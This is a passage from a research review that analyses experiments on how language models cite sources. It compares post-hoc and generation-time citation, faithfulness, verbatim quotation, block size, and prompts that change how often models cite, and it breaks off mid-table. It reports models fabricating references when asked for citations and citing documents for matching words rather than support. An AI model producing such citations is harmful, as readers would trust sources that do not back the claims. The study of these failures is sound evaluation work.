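On REASONS, by contrast, coverage was higher than recall. The generation-time method that used only a prompt had recall of 0.020 and coverage of 0.954. My guess, which would fit both cases, is that coverage counts the items with any citation, right or wrong, and that the team calculated precision and recall on those items alone. However, one of the paper's figures calls the measure "entailed coverage", which suggests a different definition.

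If the guess is right, CoT Citation's recall over all FEVER claims was roughly 0.881 × 0.272, or 0.24, and its F1 was 0.39 instead of 0.94. The same correction gives CEG an F1 of 0.65, which puts it above CoT Citation instead of below. The results suggest that CoT Citation was rarely wrong when it cited on FEVER, but they don't show that it correctly cited 94% of the claims.

Another result in the appendix looks doubtful. On ALCE, the post-hoc method without retrieval had perfect precision and an F1 of 0.881, and adding retrieval lowered the F1 to 0.340. The paper doesn't explain this drop, although it describes the gains from retrieval as consistent across both approaches and all datasets. The paper's sample prompt for this method also has the model give the answer and the citations in one response, so the method is only loosely "post-hoc".

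Post-hoc citation did modestly better in the human ratings. Two librarians rated 100 items for each method and dataset, and counted an answer as correct only if its cited sources backed every claim. On average, 78% of post-hoc answers and 69% of generation-time answers passed. "Citation hallucination" affected 37% of post-hoc answers and 41% of generation-time answers. At least 15% of post-hoc answers must have counted as both fully supported and hallucinated, since 78% and 37% add up to 115%. This is possible because the hallucination label includes real sources outside the dataset's reference collection. The post-hoc and generation-time averages also cover different mixes of methods and datasets, because some methods did not run on every dataset.

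Saxena and colleagues recommend post-hoc citation for high-stakes uses and generation-time citation where precision is critical, such as strict claim verification. These categories overlap, because a claim about a drug dose, for example, is high-stakes largely because a wrong source could do harm, and that is also a reason to want precision. Generation-time citation was also not reliably more precise. CoT Citation, a generation-time method, had higher precision than the post-hoc method CEG on FEVER (1.000 against 0.827), but much lower precision on ALCE (0.239 against 0.626) and LongBench-Cite (0.155 against 0.435).

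Even on FEVER, the better method depends on how much harm a false citation does compared with a missing one. Suppose that coverage means the share of claims with a citation, that each cited claim has one citation, and that every claim has a source available. Out of 100 claims, CoT Citation would cite 27, all correctly, and CEG would cite 74, about 13 of them wrongly. CoT Citation would avoid those 13 false citations but leave 47 more claims uncited, so it is the better choice only if a false citation does more than about three and a half times as much harm as a missing one. A developer who considers false citations that harmful could also raise the threshold of a post-hoc verifier, which the study did not test.

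### Trading one error for another, or reducing both

Some changes only make a system more or less likely to cite. Van Dort and Heuss made such changes directly by amplifying or weakening the components in Llama that drive citation. Across their whole set of short questions, amplifying these components produced more correct citations and slightly more spurious ones, while weakening them reduced both. The best combined result came from amplifying them by only 10%.

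Retrieval can improve both precision and coverage. When Saxena and colleagues added it to the prompt-only generation-time method on FEVER, precision rose from 0.287 to 0.781 and coverage from 0.502 to 0.702, because the model had better evidence to cite.

In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) separated the effect of finding sources from the effect of reading them. Chaganti ran one 4-billion-parameter model on a laptop and gave it 63 research questions, each based on the title and abstract of a real paper. Recall was measured against the reference lists of those 63 papers, and the collection of 1,062 documents included every paper they cited. Support was the share of cited claims that an automatic judge found to be backed by their sources.

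Showing the model the first 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of the first 400 raised support from 0.45 to 0.58. The average number of cited claims per report also rose, from 19.2 to 20.7, so the improvement didn't come from citing less. Recall stayed near 0.40. Reading more of each source could hardly raise it, because the search component found only 43% of the listed papers and the model already cited more than 90% of those.

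Chaganti then gave the model the listed papers directly. With 1,500 characters of each paper, recall rose from 0.40 to 0.60 and support stayed at 0.58. With only 400 characters, recall rose by a similar amount, but support fell from 0.45 to 0.37. Better sources therefore raised recall without reducing support only when the model could read enough of them. No real search component would find every listed paper, so this test shows the most that better search might achieve.

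A second automatic judge confirmed the gain from longer extracts, though the two judges agreed on only 75% of individual claims. It is unclear whether the gain came from the amount of text or its position, since the first 400 characters mostly cover the title and the start of the abstract. Even with the longer extracts, about 42% of cited claims lacked support.

Repairing the reports afterwards, by contrast, mostly reduced false citations while increasing omissions. In a separate test with shorter reports, Chaganti added a filter that dropped unsupported claims. Support rose from 0.44 to 0.69, but recall fell from 0.39 to 0.27. Rewriting weak claims or finding new sources for them gave similar results. Chaganti's combined score, which is support multiplied by recall, rose only from 0.17 to between 0.18 and 0.20 with the three repairs.

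### Wrong answers and incomplete citations

Low recall can result from a wrong answer, which no citation method could fix because no source will support it. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure*, call this response failure and distinguish it from citation failure, in which the answer is right but the cited evidence is incomplete. In their example, the question is when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document names Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. Answering "1960" is a response failure. Giving the correct date but citing only the second document is a citation failure, because a reader can't confirm from that document that Kinshasa is the capital.

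Buchmann and Gurevych built CiteControl, a benchmark with known answers and evidence. They gave each of 18 models about 20 documents per question and calculated citation recall twice, once over all questions and once over only those the model had answered correctly. To stop a model from gaining by citing everything, they counted only its first citations, up to one more than the number needed.

On MuSiQue, whose questions require two to four linked facts, Llama-3.1-8B had a recall of 44.7% over all questions and 54.3% over those it answered correctly. GPT-5.2 had 80.2% and 87.0%. Wrong answers therefore accounted for part of the low recall, but even GPT-5.2 missed about 13% of the evidence for answers it got right. On questions that needed only one document, almost every model with more than 3 billion parameters had recall above 95%.

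Most models cited too few documents on the harder questions. They usually cited the document that contained the answer but often left out those needed for earlier steps, such as the one that identifies the capital. For most models, precision also fell from the first citation in an answer to the last, so they seem to list their most reliable citations first. Asking such a model for more citations would then add weaker ones, much as lowering a threshold does. The GPT models were an exception, with high precision throughout.

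CiteControl also suggests that the best time to cite depends on the model. A search tool that chose sources after the answer was written had higher average recall than the citations of the three Llama models tested, including the 8B model that Saxena and colleagues used. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B's own citations were better than the tool's. The advantage that Saxena and colleagues found for citing afterwards may therefore partly reflect their use of a weak model.

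Buchmann and Gurevych also combined three signals: the model's own citations, a search tool's rankings, and the model's attention, meaning how strongly it draws on each document as it writes. For all six models they tested, the combination scored higher on average than the model's own citations. Some of this gain may come from citing more documents. The combined method selects a set number, while a model writing its own citations often stops early, and extra documents don't lower recall.

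### Sources that support a claim without having produced it

In post-hoc citation, the system may find the source only after the model has made the claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the source supports the claim and influenced the model in making it. If a model states from its training alone that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and the system then finds a page that supports this, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call post-rationalization. They regard post-hoc citations as unfaithful by design, but argue that generation-time citations can be unfaithful too.

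The researchers tested Command-R+, a model with 104 billion parameters built to answer from retrieved documents. The model first answered questions with citations. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from an answer, such as "Carl Weathers", and added it to a document unrelated to the claim, in one case a page about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. They ran the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered document for the same phrase.

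The model cited the altered document in 273 of 476 tests (57%) in which the team had planted the phrase in a relevant document that the model hadn't cited before. This is the source of the widely quoted result that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but it is not a share of ordinary citations. The rate was 12% with randomly chosen documents and 55% with documents that the model had already cited for something else. All three figures exclude cases in which the phrase did not reappear in the new answer.

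The experiment shows that matching words can be enough for the model to cite a document. It is weaker evidence about correct citations, because most of the altered documents did not support the claim, so citing them was an ordinary false citation. In the Carl Weathers example, the model kept its two original citations and added the altered document as a third, which doesn't show that it had ignored the first two.

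Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and found much lower rates. The model cited the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web text. They kept every case, including those in which the phrase did not reappear. They also allowed only one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only in place of the original source. Command-R+ cited three documents per statement on average and could add another without dropping the original. The difference in citation format probably explains part of the gap, although the models and the planted phrases also differed.

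In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After they added only the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary. They acknowledge that the model may have been following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the plot summary now contained those words.

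The mechanism that van Dort and Heuss found in Llama supports the same conclusion. The model's decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document, and less on its internal representation of the answer. When asked for the capital of Uganda, a model that relies on this shortcut will often cite a supporting source, because documents that mention Uganda are more likely than others to name its capital. But it will also cite documents about Uganda that don't mention the capital.

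Researchers disagree about what a system should do with a claim that the model makes from memory. Wallat and colleagues would leave it uncited or label its source as "model memory", even if a retrieved document supports it. Buchmann and Gurevych would cite the document, because they think the purpose of a citation is to let readers verify the answer. Under the first policy, leaving a supported claim uncited can be correct, although it would count as an omission in a recall score.

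Citing afterwards is more useful for a reader who only wants to confirm a claim, since a supporting source is just as good whenever the system found it. Faithfulness matters more when the reader takes the citation as a sign that the system weighed the evidence. For example, a model may generate an outdated population figure from its training data and then find an old page that supports it, while a newer page in the same search results gives a different number. The citation would be correct, but the reader would not know that the sources disagree. Methods that select the evidence before writing the claim are meant to prevent this.

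## Experiments on tying each claim to exact evidence

A citation to a whole document leaves the reader to find the passage that supports the claim. Some systems also quote the passage, so that a reader can check the claim against it and a program can check that the quotation appears in the document. Citing evidence this precisely is still uncommon. Of the papers that Schreieder and colleagues surveyed, only 12% link text to individual sentences and 2% to individual tokens, while most use whole documents or paragraphs.

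A system that must cite exact evidence has to find the right words as well as the right document. This stricter requirement could make the system more conservative, with fewer but better citations, or just give it more ways to fail. Experiments published in 2026 found some of both, depending on the exact requirement.

### Prompting, constrained decoding and matching

Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, tested a format called FullCite, which requires a document identifier and a word-for-word quotation after every claim. They compared three ways of getting a model to follow the format.

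The first method is to request the format in the prompt without enforcing it. The second is constrained decoding, which sets the model's probabilities for forbidden next tokens to zero and rescales the rest. In FullCite, a small program tracks whether the model is writing a claim, an identifier or a quotation. Inside a quotation, the program allows only tokens that fit the text of the cited document.

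The third method is approximate matching. The model writes freely, and a program then searches the document the model named for the passage that shares the most words with its quotation. If the overlap (the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both texts) reaches 0.7, the real passage replaces the model's version. In one case, the document said "culturally responsible" and the model wrote "culturally responsive". Constrained decoding would fail on that one word and restart the answer, while approximate matching finds the original sentence.

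With both constrained decoding and matching, the model gets up to three retries. If they all fail, the system replies that it can't answer from the documents provided.

The team tested Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on BioASQ (biomedical questions with five documents each), ASQA (ambiguous factual questions with fewer than two documents on average) and ExpertQA (questions from 32 fields with about three documents each). The document score is the F1 between the documents an answer cites and those the dataset lists as relevant. The evidence-span score measures how well the quotations match passages marked as evidence. Only BioASQ came with these passages marked, so the team used GPT-5.4-mini to mark them in the other two datasets. Each table cell gives the document score, then the span score.

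| Dataset and model | Prompting | Matching | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ, Qwen3-8B | 58.1 / 6.2 | 49.3 / 24.2 | 43.4 / 17.4 |
| BioASQ, Gemma-3-12B | 36.6 / 28.8 | 43.4 / 20.9 | 38.9 / 20.8 |
| ASQA, Qwen3-8B | 33.9 / 12.8 | 81.0 / 61.9 | 74.6 / 55.1 |
| ASQA, Gemma-3-12B | 18.2 / 12.4 | 53.2 / 41.8 | 39.4 / 30.0 |
| ExpertQA, Qwen3-8B | 56.4 / 5.6 | 53.9 / 28.4 | 65.8 / 27.2 |
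| ExpertQA, Gemma-3-12B | 42.2 / 16.0 | 44.2 / 30.1 | 56.1 / 27.3 |

With Qwen3-8B on BioASQ, matching raised the span score from 6.2 to 24.2 and lowered the document score from 58.1 to 49.3. Yeginbergen and colleagues describe this as trading document coverage for span precision. But the opposite happened with Gemma on the same questions, and on ASQA both scores rose for both models.

Both scores could rise mainly because the prompted models had left out many citations. On BioASQ's yes/no questions, they gave a citation only 35.6% of the time, compared with 91.5% under matching and 90.4% under constrained decoding. They tended to answer with a plain yes or no and write a sentence or two before citing anything. ASQA has no yes/no questions, but prompted answers cited too little there as well. Matching raised the share of answers that cited every relevant document from 15.3% to 39.9%. When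 a system mainly errs by omitting citations, requiring one after every claim can add many correct ones.

The enforced formats may partly explain why Qwen's document score fell on BioASQ. Prompted models named the right document there but gave no quotation about 13% of the time. Such a citation counts towards the document score but not the span score, and the enforced formats don't allow it. Omission doesn't explain the fall, since filling in missing citations should raise the document score. Filling them in could lower the score if the team had left uncited answers out of the prompted average, but the paper doesn't specify this.

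Enforcement also lowered the score for correct answers on BioASQ's yes/no questions, from 81.8 with prompting to 69.5 with matching and 63.9 with constrained decoding. Yeginbergen and colleagues attribute the prompted models' lead to their omitted citations, and argue that a correct answer without a source is not enough for this task. That is a fair definition of the task, but enforcement still leaves a reader who mainly wants the right answer worse off.

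Refusals make the ASQA gains harder to interpret. The system refused 41.7% of ASQA questions under matching and 56.6% under constrained decoding, compared with 0.2% under prompting. The team had already discarded about 350 examples whose documents contained no explicit evidence. The paper doesn't report which model had these refusal rates or how refusals affect the scores. If Qwen refused 41.7% of the questions, its document score of 81.0 must exclude them, because counting them as zero would cap the score at 58.3. The comparison would then favour the stricter methods, because they would be scored only on the questions they answered.

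A simpler method, which wrote the answer without citations and then searched the supplied documents for the sentences closest to each claim, did better on two of the datasets. It scored 93.7 for documents and 75.1 for spans on ASQA, and 82.5 and 32.7 on ExpertQA. On BioASQ, with five documents to choose from, it scored only 47.4 and 16.8. ASQA has fewer than two documents per question, so there is little chance of picking the wrong one.

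### What constrained decoding can and cannot guarantee

Constrained decoding guarantees that a quotation is real, yet it scored below matching on both measures for both models on ASQA and BioASQ. The constraint itself need not do harm. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, show that masking tokens can't make a correct answer less likely, as long as the prompt, format and reasoning stay the same and the constraint permits that answer. If a correct answer *y* has *T* tokens, its probability under the constraint is

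$$P_{\text{constrained}}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T}$$

Here *Z* at each step is the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens. It is never above 1, so dividing by it can't lower a probability. For example, if the model gives the right next word a probability of 0.3 and all permitted words together 0.5, masking raises the right word's probability to 0.6. But if the constraint forbids the right answer, that answer's probability falls to zero. In tests on eleven open models, Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompt and format were the same. They tested mathematics and letter puzzles, so they didn't directly measure how well constrained models choose evidence.

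FullCite doesn't always meet the condition in that proof. Some ASQA documents may imply an answer without stating it, in which case no permitted quotation fully supports the claim. The constraint also allows the model to quote any passage in the cited document, including irrelevant ones. Retries probably make a careful choice of evidence less likely, because each one raises the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, by 0.5. The temperature starts at 0.7 and would reach 2.2 on the third retry.

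Models can struggle even to copy a passage exactly. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked three small models to reproduce requested passages from contracts, scientific papers, code and random strings. On average, the models reproduced 51.9% of the passages exactly. A rule that allowed only continuations found in the source scored 51.6%, and one that copied the longest matching stretch scored 26.3%. Neither rule reliably identified where the requested passage should start and stop.

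The team then trained a small add-on that decides when to start copying, proposes a length and checks the proposed text token by token. It slightly raises or lowers the model's preference for continuing, which matters most when continuing and stopping are almost equally likely. This raised the average to 70.3%. In one case, the original model had stopped after the first sentence of a laboratory procedure, and the add-on made it continue to the next. Early stops like this are easy to miss in a citation because a quotation can match the source word for word and still leave out half of the evidence.

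### Accurate quotations that support only part of the claim

Incomplete quotations were the main problem for most of the models that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested in *Verifiable by Construction*. They gave fourteen models 222 questions about heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o-mini had written the questions from four American clinical guidelines, so the answers were known to be in the source material. All fourteen models received the same relevant guideline sections, which a separate model had selected. The prompt asked for two or three short sentences, with a short verbatim quotation after each clinical claim.

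The evaluation followed each claim through four stages:

1. A program splits the answer into sentences, and a model keeps those that make a clinical claim.
2. The program checks whether the claim has a citation. Each citation counts only for the nearest claim before it.
3. The program checks whether the quotation appears in the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting and for marked gaps.
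4. A model acting as judge reads the question, the claim and its quotations, and decides whether the quotations support every point, some points or none, or contradict the claim.

Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, claimed that a pregnant patient should take 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The passage it quoted gives the dose and the purpose but not when to start. The claim passes the first three stages but gets only partial support at the fourth.

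The table shows the percentage of each model's claims that remained after each stage. The last column adds the results of a later search for better quotations.

| Model | Any citation | Verbatim quotation | At least partial support | Full support | Full support after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
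| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were almost equal until the last stage. Both gave a verbatim quotation for about 98% of their claims, but the quotations fully supported 75.6% of GPT-5.4's claims and only 37.1% of Opus 5's. Checking only that the quotations are real would therefore miss this difference.

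The weakest models failed earlier. Nearly a third of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations didn't match the source, and it often ended its answers with an uncited summary. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, where each could count for only one claim. When Zhang and colleagues let a citation count for up to five preceding claims, the share of its claims with a citation rose from 49.6% to 86.3%. Many of the claims that had seemed uncited therefore had a citation later in the answer, but a reader would still have to work out which citation belonged to which claim.

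Opus 5 made 401 claims with a verbatim quotation that didn't fully support them. Of these, 347 (87%) added something the quotation didn't mention. Far fewer turned a cautious recommendation into a firm one or widened the group of patients to whom the advice applied.

Opus 5 also wrote longer sentences, which contain more points that need support, but GPT-5.4 did better at every length. Among claims of fewer than 25 words that had a verbatim quotation, 59.3% of Opus 5's and 81.0% of GPT-5.4's were fully supported. Among those of 35 words or more, the rates were 28.1% and 72.1%. If Opus 5 had written the same mix of lengths as GPT-5.4, its rate across all claims with a verbatim quotation would have risen from 37.8% to about 45%, far below GPT-5.4's 76.9%.

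The percentages vary with the run and the judge. Opus 5 scored 43.4% and 43.2% in two repeat runs, so its headline figure of 37.1% is the lowest of three. GPT-5.4 also scored slightly higher in its repeats. A stricter judge, Grok 4.3, found full support for 29.6% of Opus 5's quoted claims and 64.1% of GPT-5.4's. The gap between the models remained large in every comparison. Two of the researchers also labelled 70 cases by hand and agreed with the main judge on about 90% of them.

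### Evidence the model had but did not quote

If a quotation was incomplete, the model might have added a detail from memory, or it might have failed to quote supporting text that was in the guidelines. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues took each partially supported claim that contained an unsupported addition and gave it to another model, along with all the guideline sections the original model had received. They asked this second model to copy out the supporting text.

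For Opus 5, the search returned verbatim text for 316 of 345 claims. Adding these to the 244 claims that already had full support gives 560 of 658, or 85.1%. The guideline sections apparently contained evidence for most of the claims that Opus 5 had failed to support. Buchmann and Gurevych call this citation failure.

The 85.1% is probably somewhat too high. The program checked that the new passages appeared in the guidelines, but the researchers didn't send them back to the judge to confirm that they completed the evidence. Only the search model assessed whether the text supported the whole claim. Still, the estimate would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. Even if a third of the recovered passages were inadequate, Opus 5 would reach about 69%.

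If a conservative system removed every Opus 5 quotation that didn't fully support its claim, precision would rise. But if the search results are right, at least 316 claims would become omissions, because supporting text was available for them. Readers would also lose quotations that gave part of the evidence. A deployed system could fix many of these claims by running a second search and replacing bad citations with better ones.

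The original instruction also contributed to the problem. It asked for a *short* quotation, and some models may have left out evidence to keep it short. When the researchers asked for a passage that supported every point in the claim, the share of claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for Opus 5 and from 75.6% to 88.2% for GPT-5.4. Across the fourteen models, quotations became about 27% longer, while the share of claims with a citation changed little for most of them. Some of Opus 5's 17-point gain may be chance, since it had reached about 43% in the repeat runs.

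### Are larger citable units better?

If short quotations leave out evidence, citing larger pieces of text could help. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* They cut long documents into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and asked four models to cite the blocks by number. The models always received the whole document, and only the block size changed.

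Larger blocks naturally contain more evidence. To separate the size of the unit from the amount of text, the team calculated a citation volume for each claim:

$$\text{volume} = \text{blocks cited} \times \text{sentences per block}$$

Four single sentences and one four-sentence block both have a volume of 4. The researchers sorted the claims into volume ranges after the models had answered, and compared block sizes only within the same range.

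For Llama-70B at a volume of 4 to 7 sentences, citation F1 rose from 0.507 with single sentences to 0.687 with four-sentence blocks, though the 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap (0.309 to 0.657 for single sentences, 0.526 to 0.851 for blocks). At 8 to 15 sentences, eight-sentence blocks did best, with an F1 of 0.667 compared with 0.372 for single sentences. The other three models also did better with blocks in these ranges. In most cases, answer correctness changed much less than citation F1.

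Wang and colleagues suggest that citing single sentences separates evidence that belongs together. In their example, one sentence names a medieval nobleman, Alberic III, and the sentences after it give the relationship needed to answer the question. The model cited only the sentence with the name, which could not support the claim alone. A larger block would have included all of these sentences.

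If this explanation is right, blocks should improve recall, which here measures how fully the cited text supports the claim. But for Llama-70B at 4 to 7 sentences, recall was highest with single sentences, and the F1 gain came from precision. Wang and colleagues have a second explanation that fits this result better. They argue that models often find the right part of a document but misjudge where the evidence begins and ends, and that a larger block makes this error matter less.

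The way the study measures precision could produce much of this gain by itself. A cited block counts as correct if any part of it contains relevant information. Suppose only sentence 6 supports a claim. A model that cites sentences 5, 6, 7 and 8 separately has a precision of 1/4, while one that cites them as a single block has a precision of 1. Both models cite the same text and have a recall of 1, but F1 is 0.4 for the first and 1.0 for the second.

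Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this measure favours larger blocks, but reply that a model that judges sentences well would cite only sentence 6 and get full marks. However, that citation would have a volume of 1, and the main analysis excludes such claims. With four-sentence blocks, a claim that needs only one sentence falls in the 4-to-7 range once the model cites the right block. The analysis therefore compares different sets of claims, with 379 for which the model picked at least four separate sentences and 1,037 for which it usually needed to pick only one block. Controlling for the amount of cited text doesn't make these two tasks equally difficult.

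The benefit also varied by task. Blocks of 4 to 7 sentences raised Llama-70B's F1 from 0.652 to 0.865 on summaries of government reports. On HotpotQA, F1 was 0.524 with single sentences and 0.516 with four-sentence blocks. HotpotQA's questions combine facts from different documents, which a block of neighbouring sentences can't bring together.

The evidence for broken context is stronger when claims cite more text. When claims cited 16 to 31 sentences, Llama-70B's recall was highest with four-sentence blocks, and the 120-billion-parameter model's was highest with eight-sentence blocks. Recall fell with larger blocks, which Wang and colleagues attribute to irrelevant text distracting the model.

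### What larger units cost the checker

Comparing block sizes with the amount of text held fixed doesn't show the burden that larger blocks place on readers. If one sentence is enough to support a claim, a system that cites blocks of 16 makes the reader look through 15 others. Wang and colleagues checked 200 claims by hand and found blocks of 16 or more sentences tiring to read. Blocks of one or two sentences often lacked the context they needed, so they preferred blocks of four to eight. These are their own impressions, and they didn't measure reading time.

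*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studied 162 people who checked facts that an AI had extracted from science articles. One group received the full article and another received three paragraphs that a search tool had picked. A correct judgment took 45.8 seconds on average with the full article and 33.0 seconds with the paragraphs. Accuracy was 85.7% with the full article and 83.1% with the paragraphs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

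The paragraphs may have been less useful for answers that combined several points. Participants judged these more accurately with the full article, though the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants given the paragraphs accepted only 64.7% of the answers, although about 70% were correct. Irons and colleagues suggest that they may have rejected answers when the paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm them. An incomplete quotation could likewise lead readers to reject a true claim in an AI answer.

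### Strict about support or strict about form

A rule can reject evidence because it doesn't support the claim or because it has the wrong form, and the reason for rejection largely determines which errors the rule reduces. A stricter check for support raises precision but lowers recall, as a higher citation threshold does. Refusing to answer when no source states the answer similarly avoids some unsupported claims but leaves the reader with nothing to check.

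Rules about the form of a quotation can exclude evidence that supports the claim. FullCite's word-for-word requirement rejected quotations that were one word off, even some that pointed to the right passage. It gave lower document and span scores than approximate matching on ASQA and BioASQ. On ExpertQA, it gave higher document scores but slightly lower span scores.

Asking for short quotations in the clinical study had a similar effect. Under that instruction, 37.8% of Opus 5's quoted claims had full support (its precision), and its recall over all claims was 37.1%. With a prompt for complete evidence instead, precision rose to about 56% and recall to 54%.

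The effect of demanding complete evidence also depends on whether the model can supply it. The same stricter instruction that improved the stronger model's evidence mostly led the weaker GPT-4.1-mini to quote less. Its precision rose slightly, from 36% to 39%, but the share of its claims with a verbatim quotation fell from 36.3% to 21.1%, and its recall fell from 13.2% to 8.3%.

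## Experiments on instructions and training rewards that change how readily a model cites

Besides setting rules about evidence, developers can tell a model to cite, allow it not to, or reward it for citing during training. Several of the experiments on instructions used models that answered from memory, without a search tool. When such a model cannot recall a source for a claim, it can only invent one or leave the claim uncited.

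### Asking for citations

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) gave open models 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine. A third of the questions concerned well-known sources, a third obscure ones, and a third had no real source. One prompt contained only the question, and another also asked for at least two academic citations. In post-trained models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and give answers people like, asking for citations raised the share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34% to 74%.

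A model that obeys the request has to invent something when a question has no source. But even if every answer to those questions contained a fabrication, more than half of the answers to the other questions must have contained one too. Longer answers don't explain the rise either. A prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources led to fabrications in only 45% of answers.

Part of the rise comes from the larger number of citations, because one fabrication is enough to count against a whole answer. Across all the models, about two-thirds of answers had a citation with or without the request, but the average number per answer rose from 0.87 to 1.48. Adjusting for this number made the estimated effect much smaller but did not remove it. The size of the rise also depends on how the references are checked. Under Naboulsi's preregistered procedure, which accepted some invented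 references as real, the rise was from 32% to 57%.

Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in commercial systems. They generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and checked the references against three databases. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. Prompts without constraints more often led to unsupported claims about concepts, so relaxing the requirements didn't make the documents reliable.

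Thirty-six documents is an average of nine per system, and the prompts divide those nine further, so one or two bad documents could change the result for any combination of system and prompt. For comparison, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models and found hallucination rates from 11.4% to 56.8%. When models differ that much, nine documents per system can suggest a direction but can't give a reliable rate. An "inconsistent" reference may also be a real paper with a wrong detail, and a valid one may not support the claim it accompanies.

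### Adding constraints while the number of citations stays fixed

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, always demanded a set number of references and varied the other requirements. Four models each wrote a paragraph with references, from memory, on 144 research questions. There were five prompts:

- The baseline prompt asked for five references.
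- The time-window prompt asked for five references from a given range of years, which always ended in 2025 and typically spanned five years.
- The survey prompt asked for eight references, organised into three or four approaches to the topic.
- The non-disclosure prompt asked for five references and told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents.
- The combined prompt imposed all three constraints and asked for eight references.

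A program looked up each reference in two databases and labelled it existing, fabricated or unresolved. Each cell in the table gives the percentage existing and then the percentage fabricated. The rest were unresolved.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.1-8B | Qwen 2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.1 / 15.7 | 23.5 / 28.1 | 6.8 / 36.9 | 9.0 / 44.2 |
| Time window | 11.9 / 34.7 | 1.9 / 45.1 | 1.1 / 39.4 | 1.4 / 45.5 |
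| Survey | 47.5 / 16.1 | 20.3 / 30.2 | 3.8 / 43.6 | 2.0 / 54.7 |
| Non-disclosure | 34.9 / 16.5 | 17.5 / 31.7 | 4.5 / 39.8 | 7.8 / 41.0 |
| Combined | 10.6 / 35.9 | 0.5 / 45.2 | 0.8 / 38.6 | 0.1 / 50.7 |

The time window reduced the number of confirmed references more than any other single constraint. Claude Sonnet still gave five references per answer, but the number the program could confirm fell from about 1.9 to 0.6. Almost all the references had dates inside the window, so they would have passed a check of format and dates. Models are least likely to have memorised recent papers, so the drop may be due more to recency than to time windows in general.

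With the survey prompt, Claude Sonnet's confirmed references rose from 1.9 to 3.8 per answer, while its fabricated ones rose only from 0.8 to 1.3. Qwen gave more references overall, but its confirmed ones fell from about 0.45 to 0.15 per answer. Asking for more citations can thus draw out real sources that a model has learned but had no room to mention, but a model that has learned few sources fills the extra places with fabricated ones. The survey prompt also changed how the text was organised, so the number of references requested may not be the only cause of these changes.

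The non-disclosure prompt had small effects, which could be due to chance for Claude Sonnet and Qwen. Part of the decline may also come from how citations were checked, because models given this prompt more often left out the DOI, the standard identifier for a paper, and a real paper is harder to confirm without one. The combined prompt was only slightly worse than the time window alone.

The unresolved label covers 36% to 61% of references, depending on the model and prompt. Zhao and colleagues checked 35 of these by hand and found 16 fabricated, 4 real, and 15 still unclear. The fabrication rates in the table are therefore probably too low. The models are also old, so the differences between prompts are more informative than the rates. None of the prompts allowed a model to give fewer references when it was unsure.

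### Permission to leave a citation out

Naboulsi tested such a permission with a prompt that told the models uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. The share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32%. Models responded much less when researchers announced penalties for wrong answers. A model can still answer a question without a citation, which may be why models omit citations more readily than they withhold answers.

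*Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (Liao, 2026) measured how permission to omit uncertain citations changes models' answers. Four models answered 118 multiple-choice questions on civil law from Taiwan's bar examination, five times each, and had to explain their reasoning. The prompt didn't ask for citations, but most answers named an article of law anyway. Liao then added a sentence to the prompt saying that a model unsure of the exact article number could reason without naming one.

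The last column of the table comes from a separate test, in which Liao asked the models directly for the article that governed each case and accepted up to three suggestions. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Answers naming an article, before → after | Correct answers, before → after | Governing article found when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 70.7 → 5.3 | 71.3 → 71.5 | 6.8 |
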